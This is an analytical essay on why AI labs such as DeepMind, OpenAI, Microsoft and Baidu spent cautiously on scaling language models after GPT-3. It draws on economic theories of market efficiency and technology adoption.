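OpenAI estimated that training AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor from 2017, took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, just over half of the 3,640 that GPT-3 used. The same amount of compute could have trained a language model with about 89 billion parameters on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. That is nearly 60 times the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI announced more than a year after AlphaGo Zero.

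This comparison makes the switch from games to language look easier than it was. Much of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into practice games, which many chips can play separately. A large language model has to be split across chips that constantly exchange results. *Scaling Language Models*, DeepMind's paper on its model Gopher, reports that the model and the data needed to update it took up 160 times the memory of a single processor core, so the team had to combine several ways of dividing the work.

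Even so, AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that DeepMind would pay for compute. Its leaders had approved what was then the largest training run OpenAI knew of, for a Go-playing program with no obvious customers. They evidently thought they would learn more by using compute on games than on language.

### Why Hassabis doubted language

Hassabis later explained that judgement to Sebastian Mallaby, in conversations over almost three years after the release of ChatGPT. Mallaby drew on them for his history of DeepMind, a chapter of which appeared in UX Magazine as *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Hassabis recalled asking himself how much somebody would know after reading all of Wikipedia. He thought the person would know a lot, but probably would not understand that a dropped glass smashes, or what it feels like to pick one up. Researchers call this the grounding problem, because a system that has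 only seen words has nothing to connect them to. Hassabis expected an intelligent machine to need experience of a world, through either a robot's body or a simulation.

He also thought there was too little text. He would have guessed that describing the range of possible human behaviour took around 10⁵⁰ bits of information. The internet holds roughly 14 trillion words, or about 10¹³, so by that estimate a model trained on all of them would have missed almost everything. Hassabis said he would have expected the result to be "pathetic".

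If either doubt had been correct, a larger budget would not have helped, because a bigger network cannot learn what its data does not contain. Hassabis evidently saw little chance that a much larger language model would be much more capable, which is disbelief in scaling for text. Somebody with both doubts could still expect a simple network to become very capable if it was large enough and learned in a rich enough simulation. OpenAI's scaling laws for text did not settle this disagreement, because they described how well models predict words, and Hassabis doubted that predicting words would lead to understanding.

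Hassabis's recollections could have shifted with hindsight, but DeepMind's original business plan supports them. It listed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" among "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses". Hassabis also had little to gain by admitting that he had misjudged grounding, although admitting a scientific error may be easier than admitting that he had run his laboratory badly.

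The doubt was reasonable given the evidence in 2020. GPT-3 had trouble with everyday physics, as you would expect from a model without experience of the world. Hassabis now thinks language is more grounded than he had assumed, partly because people who have experienced the world test the models and give them feedback. OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 on such feedback when it announced the model, so part of his explanation for why he was wrong depends on a later change in how models were trained.

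But GPT-3 was also evidence against his second doubt. It had learned to translate, answer questions and pick up new tasks from only about 2% of the words on the internet, which should have surprised anyone who expected a pathetic result from training on all of them.

### Gopher and the missing year

DeepMind reacted quickly to GPT-3. *Scaling Language Models* reports that it trained Gopher, a dense model with 280 billion parameters, for 920 hours (38 days) in November and December 2020. The run must therefore have started by 23 November, less than six months after the GPT-3 paper.

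| | GPT-3 | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 280 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion |
| Operations, by the six-per-parameter rule | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Petaflop/s-days, by the same rule | 3,640 | 5,800 |
| Published | May 2020 | December 2021 |

DeepMind's own figure for Gopher is higher, at 6.3 × 10²³ operations, or about 7,300 petaflop/s-days. That is twice the total that Google's *LaMDA* (2022) gives for GPT-3. But DeepMind included operations that the chips repeated to save memory. Without those, Gopher needed 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-3. At the price Li assumed for GPT-3, DeepMind's higher figure comes to about $9 million.

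DeepMind used 4,096 of Google's TPU chips, four times as many as Google used for Meena or LaMDA. Google Brain's credit market evidently did not keep DeepMind from getting a large share of Google's chips, whatever problems it caused Brain's own researchers.

The project must have begun some time before the run, because the team first had to collect 2.35 billion documents, remove duplicates and poor-quality text, test different mixtures of sources and write software to connect groups of chips. The paper does not give a start date. Either DeepMind began after seeing GPT-3 and took less than half a year to approve the project and prepare the run, or it began earlier, which would mean some people there did not need GPT-3 to convince them.

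Then DeepMind kept Gopher private for almost a year. DeepMind (2021) announced the model on 8 December 2021, along with a paper on the social risks of language models and another on a more efficient design. The team had tested Gopher on 152 tasks, which probably explains part of the delay. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, speculates that after about 2016 DeepMind may have deliberately avoided making advanced AI look exciting. But the detailed paper that DeepMind eventually published does not look like an attempt to hide the work.

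### What outsiders could not count

On 26 October 2020, Gwern found no published rivals to GPT-3. Within four weeks, DeepMind was training a larger model. Gwern had asked whether DeepMind or Google Brain might have a GPT-4 equivalent under way on its chips, but thought they lacked the vision for it.

Gopher had been finished for months when Jones conceded that the expected projects had not appeared. Gwern's 2021 statement that nobody had built a model much bigger than GPT-3 was still defensible as worded, since Gopher was only 1.6 times the size. Gwern attributed this to a lack of belief or of willingness to pay, but that explanation was less secure because DeepMind had already paid for a model larger than GPT-3.

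More than 18 months passed between GPT-3's publication and Gopher's. A few rivals appeared in the meantime, and *Scaling Language Models* mentions two from 2021, Jurassic-1 with 178 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion. But if other laboratories had responded as quickly as DeepMind and waited as long to publish, outsiders would have seen none of their work until December 2021. So the lack of published rivals in the first months after GPT-3, and their small number for some time afterwards, is very weak evidence that companies rejected scaling.

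The delay also made progress look slower than it was to anyone who dated the model by its publication. When DeepMind published the paper, a commenter on the LessWrong post *DeepMind's Gopher more powerful than GPT-3* pointed out that the model was already a year old.

This evidence doesn't show that DeepMind had always believed in scaling language models. A laboratory that had disbelieved and then changed its mind could also have responded quickly, without any prospect of customers. Gopher is good evidence against Gwern's claim that OpenAI's rivals were too set in their ways to respond until it was too late, but it is compatible with the claim that DeepMind's leaders had doubted language models before GPT-3.

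The Gopher paper takes a middle position. It describes language models as "an ingredient towards intelligence", which would fit a plan to build intelligence part by part. The team found that size helped most with reading comprehension and fact-checking, and much less with logic and mathematics. They suggested that the smaller gains might reflect a lasting weakness of learning by predicting text, but also that new reasoning abilities might appear in larger models.

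In 2022 Gwern revised this account and wrote that both Google laboratories had "moved enormously towards scaling" since May 2020, DeepMind fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly. Gwern now thought the bigger problem was probably constraints from the top, since neither laboratory seemed able to release products and researchers kept leaving for start-ups. This makes inertia, rather than disbelief, the main explanation. Gwern said the change was to be expected after so many successful results, but in 2020 had predicted that few organisations would change their research philosophy.

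By then DeepMind was both applying and correcting OpenAI's scaling laws. In its Chinchilla project, published in spring 2022, it found that models such as GPT-3 and Gopher should have been much smaller and trained on much more text. A company that had rushed to spend $1 billion following the 2020 laws would have wasted much of it.

### Why DeepMind followed instead of leading

DeepMind had the chips and the skill to build GPT-3 first, as Godwin says. It did not try, perhaps because it had made a reasonable bet on other methods, was too attached to its existing programme, or had too little need to make products.

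There is a strong case that DeepMind's bet was reasonable in 2018 and 2019. Its methods had produced the world's best Go program, while GPT-2 wrote fluent text but, according to Mallaby, could "barely" count to five. Godwin thinks it was far from clear in 2019 that training on the internet's text would produce such capable models, and that OpenAI ran a serious risk of failure. DeepMind's other work also succeeded. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Like GPT-3's success, the prize is weak evidence about the original decision because it came later, but an early version of AlphaFold had already won an international contest in 2018.

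Even while betting mainly on other methods, DeepMind could have afforded a small test of language models in 2019, and it may have run one without publishing it. The models with 417 million, 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion parameters that it later trained alongside Gopher took about 185 petaflop/s-days in total, based on figures in *Scaling Language Models*. That is a tenth of OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. But smaller models would mostly have shown that prediction error fell smoothly as models grew. Hassabis could have accepted that result and still doubted that the models understood anything. A model large enough to do something surprising might have changed his mind, but it would have been expensive to train.

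There is also evidence that DeepMind was attached to its existing research programme. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book, quotes a passage in which Hassabis and his colleagues dismiss OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The reviewer thinks DeepMind underestimated the scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind as a result. Godwin describes a culture that measured success by papers in leading academic journals, whose reviewers often rejected engineering work as lacking novelty. Building a much larger version of an existing language model was therefore a poor way to get such a paper.

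This could explain why DeepMind followed OpenAI so easily after failing to lead. GPT-3 provided the published scores to beat that had been missing, so the same DeepMind researchers could now treat building a large language model as a competition with a measurable result. When they compared Gopher with earlier language models on 124 tasks, it beat the best of them on about 81%.

If attachment had been the main problem, DeepMind would probably have resisted scaling for longer after the evidence changed. The scaling laws appeared in January 2020, and DeepMind was training Gopher by late November, so the delay was at most about ten months, including preparation time. Attachment may have shaped the laboratory's priorities for longer. *Book Review*, a more critical essay on the blog Millicosm, argues that language models were never as central to DeepMind's strategy as to OpenAI's, and that Hassabis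 kept spreading the laboratory's effort over many scientific projects. DeepMind could accept that scaling worked without reorganising itself around it.

Google's money made that choice comfortable. According to the LessWrong review, Hassabis disliked raising funds and sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 mainly because Google could credibly promise enough compute, which suggests he thought compute was important. But the sale also meant that DeepMind did not have to impress outside investors, and Gwern describes it as easygoing, with no need to bet the company on anything. OpenAI had to be selective, and Gwern cites its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that having less compute than its rivals kept it small and focused.

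Having little pressure to sell products does not easily explain why a laboratory would not train a large language model. A laboratory that does not have to make a profit should find it easier to pay for an interesting experiment, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. For the same reason, rational doubt about commercial returns is a poor explanation for DeepMind's choices. Its leaders seem to have judged experiments by what they would teach them about intelligence, so doubts about customers would have mattered less to them than to a Google executive.

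The lack of pressure explains what happened after Gopher much better. At the end of 2020 DeepMind had Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3, but it did not sell access to the model and so learned nothing about what people would pay for. The urgency came from competitors. About five months after ChatGPT's release, when Gopher was more than two years old, Hassabis told Mallaby that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn".

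## How much did the firms that believed in scaling spend?

OpenAI believed in scaling more firmly than any other company, yet it spent only about $5 million on computing for GPT-3's training run. If disbelief alone had kept budgets low, the believers should have spent far more than everyone else. Lawsuits have since made public much of what OpenAI and its main backer, Microsoft, were thinking at the time, so we can check why they spent what they did.

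### OpenAI's shortage of money

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founding donors pledged $1 billion but delivered only a fraction of it, according to tax records cited in *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023). Elon Musk, a co-founder and the main early donor, gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, AP reports. OpenAI spent almost that much on computing in 2017 alone, about $30 million, according to testimony by Greg Brockman, another co-founder, reported in Reuters' *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026).

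Cloud companies gave OpenAI discounts on computing. According to documents GeekWire examined from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Amazon had agreed by 2016 to sell it $50 million of computing for $10 million, and Altman then persuaded Microsoft to provide $50 million of computing over three years. In emails reported by Metz and Ghaffary (2024), Musk insisted that OpenAI had to raise "billions" to be relevant compared with Google.

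In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take money from investors. OpenAI (2019) explained that it had decided to scale much faster than planned and would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. An investor who expected either to reach that cap or to lose everything could expect to break even if they thought success had a 1% chance, or about 2.6% if the payout took ten years and they discounted it at 10% a year.

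Altman told an interviewer that spring that OpenAI had "no idea" how it might generate revenue, and that it would build a generally intelligent system and ask it how to repay investors (Merchant, 2024, *AI Generated Business*). OpenAI raised its spending anyway, as a company would if it were confident about the technology and unconcerned about the market. The investors' motives are less clear. Merchant points out that after a decade of very low interest rates they were used to backing ambitious companies without profits, so some may have invested more because of the company's story than because they believed in scaling.

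Few firms believed in scaling. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that he learned in 2018 that OpenAI was raising $500 million, according to GeekWire. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, it accounted for 85% of all the capital that partners had contributed, so the others had put in only about $180 million combined. This suggests that OpenAI had trouble finding other investors.

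OpenAI expected to need still more money. In its announcement of the Microsoft deal (OpenAI, 2019), Brockman called building a product the most obvious way to cover the cost of computing, but thought this would change the company's focus. OpenAI planned to license its technology instead. In October, Altman said OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised" (Vanian, 2019). He added that Microsoft's $1 billion was cash, not credits for its cloud service.

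Brown and colleagues considered GPT-3 too expensive to retrain after test questions slipped into its training data, although at Li's price a second run would have cost less than half a percent of Microsoft's investment. OpenAI could surely have found the money, but a second run would mainly have made some of the test scores more trustworthy, without making the model noticeably better, and it would have tied up chips that other researchers wanted. Firms that believed in scaling were apparently short of computing power even when they had cash, and they still weighed the benefit of each run.

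### Why Microsoft refused, then paid

Microsoft had turned OpenAI down before. In June 2017 Musk asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips to train OpenAI's Dota 2 program. Jason Zander, an executive in Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, thought the publicity would help but wouldn't "take a complete bath to do it". OpenAI went to Google for the computing power instead.

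Microsoft's executives discussed a larger deal again in early 2018. Harry Shum, who ran AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough. According to emails quoted by Sherwood News, Nadella could not tell how OpenAI's research would help Microsoft, though he recognised that it was pushing AI further than Microsoft's own teams. Scott complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", that is, as a supplier of interchangeable chips.

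Shum's comment sounds like disbelief, but Zander and Scott were asking what Microsoft would get in return. Microsoft would have supplied computing at a loss and received mostly publicity. Even an executive who was sure OpenAI would succeed could have refused on those terms, because the company would have kept little of the value. The 2019 deal addressed this by making Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and giving it a commercial licence to the technology.

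Scott had also come to fear Google. His email to Nadella and Bill Gates of 12 June 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), became public through the US antitrust case against Google, with much of it blacked out. In it, Scott admits that he had been wrong to dismiss the game-playing programs of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain as stunts. The laboratories had since used the same infrastructure for language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. When he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models, he "got very, very worried".

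His main example was Google's language model BERT-large. Google had published the design, but Microsoft took about six months to train its own copy because its infrastructure was not good enough. In the meantime, Google had put BERT into its products and moved on to larger models. A measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just risen by 10 percentage points, and Gmail's suggestions were getting "scarily good". Scott warned that Microsoft's small deep learning teams would take time to learn to work at a larger scale, even with more resources.

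Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, as a good explanation of why he wanted the investment. The email is strong evidence of fear, because Scott wrote it privately before anyone knew how the investment would turn out, but it is weaker evidence that Microsoft accepted the scaling hypothesis. Scott clearly thought that size and infrastructure mattered, but his evidence was useful improvements from a model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. In the public part of the email, he doesn't predict that a big enough network would become generally capable. An executive who doubted that could still have wanted to stop Google's search engine from pulling further ahead.

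Nadella has given more credit to the technology, testifying that he and Scott chose OpenAI because its work on transformers and large language models looked more promising than other approaches. He testified after the investment had succeeded and while Microsoft was a defendant in Musk's suit, so his testimony deserves less weight than the email. When Microsoft was considering the investment, Gates disagreed and wanted the company to develop its own AI. In a memo asking the board to approve the $1 billion, Scott and Hood argued that Microsoft lacked the experience and talent to do this quickly or safely. They also wanted a customer that would push Azure to its limits, as Google's researchers did with Google's data centres.

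The investment would cost Microsoft less than it seemed, because OpenAI had agreed to run its projects only on Azure and much of the money would return as revenue. If OpenAI spent $800 million of the money on Azure, and the service cost Microsoft $500 million to provide, the net cost of the $1 billion investment would be $700 million. Hood thought that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure's revenue would be worth far more than Microsoft's share of the profits, which gave Microsoft a reason to invest that other backers lacked.

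### A bet in instalments

Microsoft committed its money in steps, each much larger than the last:

| Date | Microsoft's commitment | What OpenAI had achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $50 million of computing over three years | A new laboratory with little to show |
| July 2019 | $1 billion, with an option to invest a second billion | GPT-2, but no product |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion | GPT-3, on sale to developers |
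| January 2023 | Up to $10 billion | ChatGPT, with millions of daily users |

The 2019 deal gave Microsoft a real option, because the company could decide whether to invest a second billion dollars after seeing what OpenAI did with the first.

Microsoft had already promised OpenAI up to $3 billion when Jones admitted in the spring of 2021 that the forecast had failed, and when Gwern complained later that year that companies would not pay for scaling, but the 2021 deal remained secret until January 2023. The money was for the whole company over several years, and OpenAI had not yet used it to train a model much larger than GPT-3. Still, outsiders who judged by announcements missed a large commitment, as they did with DeepMind's unpublished Gopher.

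Microsoft also began asking for sales. During the negotiations in February 2021, Altman told Microsoft's executives that he wanted to make them a lot of money as quickly as possible. In 2022 he told staff that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to justify the next investment, according to notes by Mira Murati, then one of its vice presidents. OpenAI expected less than $30 million that year, according to documents Kahn obtained. Unless the two figures measure different things, OpenAI missed the target badly and Microsoft invested anyway, two months after ChatGPT came out.

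ChatGPT's popularity probably made that decision easier, but Microsoft was already considering it. GeekWire reports that in April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest the $10 billion, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft's software for its personal computers and ended up less powerful than its supplier. Nadella was clearly taking OpenAI's prospects seriously by then. The revenue target shows that Microsoft still wanted evidence of customers, so its executives could believe in the technology while doubting the returns.

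Microsoft's early 2023 projection of a $92 billion return from OpenAI could give a misleading idea of how confident the firms were. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes that return as a goal in Microsoft's planning documents, and a memo to the board projected the same return on a total investment of $13 billion. But Kahn had reported that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI limited its profit to $92 billion, so the projection matches the most that the agreement then allowed and need not be what Microsoft expected on average. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

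Microsoft's $13 billion investment would pay off on average if it had more than a 14% chance of returning $92 billion and otherwise returned nothing. If the $92 billion arrived ten years later and Microsoft discounted it at 10% a year, the chance would have to be above about 37%. Azure's profits would lower that threshold, as would a provision that raised the limit on Microsoft's return by 20% a year from 2025. Microsoft could therefore justify the investment even if it thought OpenAI would probably fail.

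### Anthropic's first $124 million

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They included Jared Kaplan and Tom Brown, who had led the scaling laws and GPT-3 papers respectively, and Dario Amodei, who had directed research at OpenAI. Few people had better reasons to expect larger models to work. The company's first funding round, in May 2021, raised $124 million.

At Li's price, Anthropic's money would have paid for 27 training runs the size of GPT-3. But a run a hundred times larger would have cost $364 million even at Jones's chip prices, about three times what the company had. A $50 million trial would have used 40% of the money before Anthropic had paid for staff or smaller experiments.

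The language model that Anthropic described in December 2021 had 52 billion parameters, less than a third as many as GPT-3. Gwern thought in 2021 that the company was making a relaxed start. It was also new and still had to hire a team and write software, and its founders had left OpenAI partly to study how to make such models safe. They could do much of that research on a model smaller than GPT-3, so its size is weak evidence of how far they thought scaling would go.

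### Baidu, Meta and Amazon

Baidu, the Chinese search company, had evidence of scaling before OpenAI did. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu's research laboratory trained networks on increasing amounts of data for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four fields, error fell along a power law, the same kind of curve that Kaplan and colleagues found two years later. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not seem to make it steeper. The researchers concluded that continued growth in computing power was important.

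Baidu could have afforded larger tests of scaling, since it spent about $2 billion on research and development in 2017. But its first dense language model larger than GPT-3, ERNIE 3.0 Titan with 260 billion parameters, appeared only in December 2021. Disbelief among its researchers probably doesn't explain the delay, given what they had written. Their managers may not have shared their view, or may have seen no use for a giant language model.

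The results also gave less reason to spend than they seem to in hindsight. Most of the language networks in the study were recurrent, an older design than the transformer and harder to spread over many chips. The curves predicted error, and nobody at Baidu had reason to think that a lower error would let a model learn new tasks from a few examples. Amodei has said that he first noticed the benefits of scale while working on speech recognition at Baidu, before he joined OpenAI. At OpenAI he found colleagues who would organise the whole laboratory around scaling.

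Meta, then called Facebook, was willing to pay for large models where they clearly brought in revenue. In 2021 its engineers described recommendation models with up to 12 trillion parameters, which help choose the posts and adverts that earn Meta its income. Most of these parameters store information about particular users and items, so the models need far less computing per parameter than GPT-3. In May 2022 Meta published OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3. The final training run used newer chips and probably cost less than $2 million. Meta could have afforded such a run many times over in 2020, and its priorities fit rational doubt about the market for language models at least as well as they fit disbelief in scaling.

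Much less is known about Amazon. It was one of OpenAI's first donors and supplied its computing until 2016, when it lost the contract to Microsoft after a disagreement that Altman blamed partly on Amazon's marketing demands. In August 2022 Amazon published AlexaTM, a language model with 20 billion parameters. These facts don't show whether Amazon's executives had considered a much larger model and rejected it.

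### What held the believers back

Lack of capital is enough to explain why OpenAI did not do the billion-dollar training run that Jones proposed. After the 2019 deal, its investors had contributed about $1.18 billion in total. One run would have used 85% of that, or 31% at the lower price of $364 million. Fortune (2023) reports that venture capital firms later bought shares at a valuation of about $20 billion, but they bought them from existing shareholders, so the money did not go to OpenAI.

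According to Kahn, OpenAI projected that in 2022 it would spend $416 million on computing and data, $89 million on staff and $39 million on other costs. Computing and data therefore made up 76% of the projected total. Kahn gives the projected loss as $544.5 million, which equals the sum of these costs, so the true loss after revenue may have been nearer $515 million. Fortune (2023) reported that losses had doubled to around $540 million in 2022, which implies a loss of about $270 million in 2021, less than the cost of a $364 million training run.

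A lack of money does not explain why OpenAI waited to train a somewhat larger model, since a $50 million run would have used about 4% of what investors had contributed by 2019. Doubts about revenue may have played a part, especially once Microsoft began asking for sales. OpenAI's leaders were unsure what people would want from their models. Early testers of ChatGPT did not know what to talk to it about, and OpenAI put the project aside for a while to try building specialised chatbots for professionals. Brockman, who had no such doubts about scaling, told Kahn that he had not known whether releasing ChatGPT would work.

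Building hardware and skills also took time. Microsoft and OpenAI needed about six months after the 2019 deal to build their first supercomputer, on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build one for OpenAI and another for itself, and had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams. Microsoft still trained large models, including Megatron-Turing NLG with Nvidia in 2021. Training it on 270 billion tokens took about 2.7 times GPT-3's compute, which would cost roughly $13 million at Li's price. Microsoft had $20 billion a year for research, but in 2019 it had needed six months just to copy BERT-large, and more money could not have removed that delay immediately.

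OpenAI's next much larger model, GPT-4, finished training in August 2022. Altman later said it cost more than $100 million, over 20 times Li's estimate of about $5 million for GPT-3. OpenAI had therefore moved up in stages, from small models to GPT-2, GPT-3 and then GPT-4, and it had sold GPT-3 to developers before taking the last step. A company with rational doubts should have made a similar market test and then tried a run of up to $50 million within a year or so. OpenAI took about twice as long and then made a larger jump. The company most convinced of scaling would have looked like a cautious investor until the middle of 2022 if judged only by the cost of its largest run.

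## Can a market leave a large, known opportunity unexploited?

The simplest argument against Jones and Gwern is that if training a much larger model in 2020 had been obviously profitable, somebody would have done it. Several of the world's richest companies were competing, venture capitalists were looking for investments, and anyone could read OpenAI's papers. Since nobody spent the billion dollars, a sceptic can conclude that the profit was smaller or less certain than it looks in hindsight.

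How convincing this is depends on how easily a person who sees an opportunity can act on it.

### Shares and training runs

Suppose a share worth $120 trades at $100. Anyone who notices can buy it without owning a factory or persuading a manager, and their buying pushes the price up to $120. A few well-funded buyers can correct the price even if everyone else is wrong.

A training run needs thousands of chips, engineers who can make them work together, and someone with the authority to commit both. An engineer at Google who was certain that a larger model would be profitable could not launch a run alone, and neither could an outsider. If the few people with that authority were mistaken, nobody else could quickly correct the mistake.

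Economists developed the theory for traded assets. In *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), Eugene Fama called a market efficient if prices always fully reflect the available information. In the weak form of the theory, that information is past prices. The semi-strong form adds everything public, such as company accounts, and the strong form adds what only insiders know. Fama thought the evidence supported the weak and semi-strong forms, but accepted that company insiders and some stock exchange officials could profit from private information.

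Fama also listed conditions that would guarantee efficiency: trading is free, information costs nothing, and everyone agrees on what the information implies for prices. Real markets meet none of these, but Fama argued that they could still be efficient as long as enough traders had the information. In 2020, anyone could read the scaling laws and GPT-3's test scores, and people disagreed mainly about what they implied. Someone who is optimistic about a share can simply buy it, but acting on optimism about a training run requires control of the chips.

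Even share prices cannot reflect everything if information is expensive. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) explained why in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. If prices already contained everything that research could reveal, nobody would pay for research. But if nobody did any research, prices would not contain it, and the first person to pay would make a profit. In their model, people buy information until the gain from it just covers the cost. When some traders buy it and others rely on the price, this happens where

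σ_U / σ_I = e^(a × c)

Here σ_U is the uncertainty (standard deviation) about the asset's return for a trader who sees only the price, σ_I is the uncertainty for a trader who paid for information, c is the cost of that information, and a measures how much traders dislike risk. If information is free, σ_U equals σ_I and the price reveals all of it. If a × c is 0.05, traders who paid nothing are about 5% more uncertain than those who paid. Prices therefore have to stay slightly wrong, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to pay for the information needed to correct them.

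Large training runs are an expensive way to get information, and in 2020 those who paid for them often published the results, as OpenAI did with its scaling laws and GPT-3's scores. A company that expected its rivals to publish had less reason to pay for its own experiments, so the industry could run too few of them even if every company acted sensibly.

Knowing that a price is wrong is also not enough if you run out of money before it corrects. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, pointed out that the specialists who look for mispriced assets mostly invest other people's money, and that their clients judge them by recent results. In their model, a fund that starts with F₁ dollars and puts D of them into an underpriced asset is left with

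F₂ = F₁ − a × D × (1 − p₂/p₁)

when the price moves from p₁ to p₂. The number a, which is different from the one in the previous formula, describes how strongly clients react to losses. If a fund invests all of its $100 million, the price falls by 10% and a is 3, the fund shrinks to $70 million. It has lost $10 million on the asset, and its clients have withdrawn another $20 million, just when the asset is cheaper than ever.

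OpenAI was in a similar position. Its leaders believed in scaling but depended on backers who could stop paying before they were proved right. Microsoft paid in instalments and began asking for sales in 2021. Both gave OpenAI a reason not to stake everything on one training run that might take years to earn anything.

### Looms, footballs and chip-making machines

Economists have also looked directly for profitable changes that firms failed to make. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with large textile firms near Mumbai. The researchers hired an international consulting company to work in randomly chosen plants. Fourteen plants got a month of diagnosis, then four months of help with 38 standard practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking stock. Six comparison plants got only the diagnosis.

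Productivity in the plants that got the full help rose by 17% in the first year, and the researchers estimated that each plant's annual profit rose by more than $300,000. The practices had been common elsewhere for decades, but some owners had never heard of them and others doubted they would help. Competition had not driven out the badly run firms, partly because owners trusted only relatives to manage their plants, so the number of available relatives limited how much a well-run firm could grow.

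In this case, researchers could test the disbelief explanation. The owners were wrong for years about what a known method would do. But customers were already buying the cloth, and thousands of factories had shown that the practices worked, whereas nobody had run a language model a hundred times larger than GPT-3. Google also employed many of the people who knew most about the technology, so its ignorance is hard to compare with that of a family firm that had never heard of preventive maintenance.

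In Sialkot, a Pakistani city that makes many of the world's footballs, the problem lay inside the firms. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes a cutting tool that the researchers invented to get more panels out of each sheet of artificial leather. It saved about 1% of the cost of a ball, enough to raise profit by more than a tenth at a firm with the industry's typical profit margin of 8%. The researchers gave the tool to 35 randomly chosen firms, and 15 months later only five were using it.

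Most of the cutters earned a fixed amount per panel. The tool slowed them down at first, and the firm kept all the savings on leather, so some cutters told the owners that the tool did not work. The researchers then picked some of these firms at random and offered one cutter and one printer in each about a month's pay if they could show the owner that they knew how to use the tool. This small payment significantly increased adoption.

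The market for computing credits that David Luan described at Google Brain created a similar conflict, since researchers had little reason to give up chips for a colleague's run, and executives depended on researchers for advice. If that conflict was the obstacle, a small reward for cooperating might have removed it. However, a football maker could find out what the tool was worth by cutting a few sheets of leather, while Google's executives had no similarly quick way to check the value of a very large language model, even with honest advice.

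In *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation* (1993), Rebecca Henderson asked why established makers of the machines that print circuits onto silicon chips kept losing their lead when a new generation of machines arrived. They might have spent too little, because a new machine would displace sales of their old one (the replacement effect), or spent enough but badly, because their engineers kept applying habits that suited the old machine. Sales alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so Henderson collected internal figures on what each firm had spent developing each product.

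Both explanations mattered. Established firms spent more than newcomers on improving existing kinds of machine, as one would expect from their incentives. But when they attempted a radically new kind, their research was significantly less productive than the newcomers', so more money would not have been enough to keep them in the lead.

Microsoft's trouble in 2019 looks like Henderson's second problem, since Microsoft took six months to copy a model whose design Google had published. Google's researchers fit that description much less well, because both of the company's laboratories later built models larger than GPT-3. Google was much worse at turning such models into products than at building them.

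Henderson's case is the closest of the three to AI in 2020, but chipmakers already wanted machines that could print finer circuits. Demand was also known in the textile and football studies. The three studies show that firms can miss a profit when the customers are already there, which makes it easier to believe that firms could also miss one when demand is uncertain. Uncertain demand also makes the mistake easier to excuse. Because researchers choose places where they expect to find unused profits, we cannot infer from these studies how common such failures are.

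### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, asks when an outsider can reasonably think that a whole society is making a mistake. The book uses three terms that people often confuse.

A market is efficient, in Yudkowsky's sense, if you cannot predict its errors. Microsoft's share price may turn out to be too high, but nobody can reliably tell in advance.

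A market is inexploitable if you cannot profit from its errors, whether or not you can see them. In Yudkowsky's example, you may correctly think that houses in a city are overpriced, but you have no practical way to bet against a particular house, so your knowledge doesn't lower the price.

A system is adequate if it leaves no cheap way of doing a lot of good unused. Hospitals could be wasteful in many ways and still be adequate if there were no known way to save thousands of lives for a few dollars each.

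Yudkowsky thinks systems become inadequate when decision-makers gain little from deciding well, when they cannot tell which of their advisers is right, or when so many parts are broken that changing any one of them would not fix the whole. All of these could happen inside a large company. A Google executive would have received little of the profit from a successful chatbot but much of the blame for an offensive one. The executive also had to decide whether to believe Noam Shazeer, who predicted trillions of dollars, or colleagues who did not.

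The terms help assess the claim that somebody would have taken the opportunity. A person can see a real opportunity and be unable to exploit it. Jones could not train a billion-dollar model, so the lack of one is not evidence that Jones was wrong. But Google's chief executive could have ordered one. If the opportunity existed, he could have exploited it, so his inaction needs a different explanation.

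### The argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano

In September 2021 Yudkowsky applied these ideas to AI in a series of online conversations. His main opponent was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who also worked on making advanced AI safe. Their discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) began with Christiano's earlier essay arguing that AI would transform the economy over years rather than overnight.

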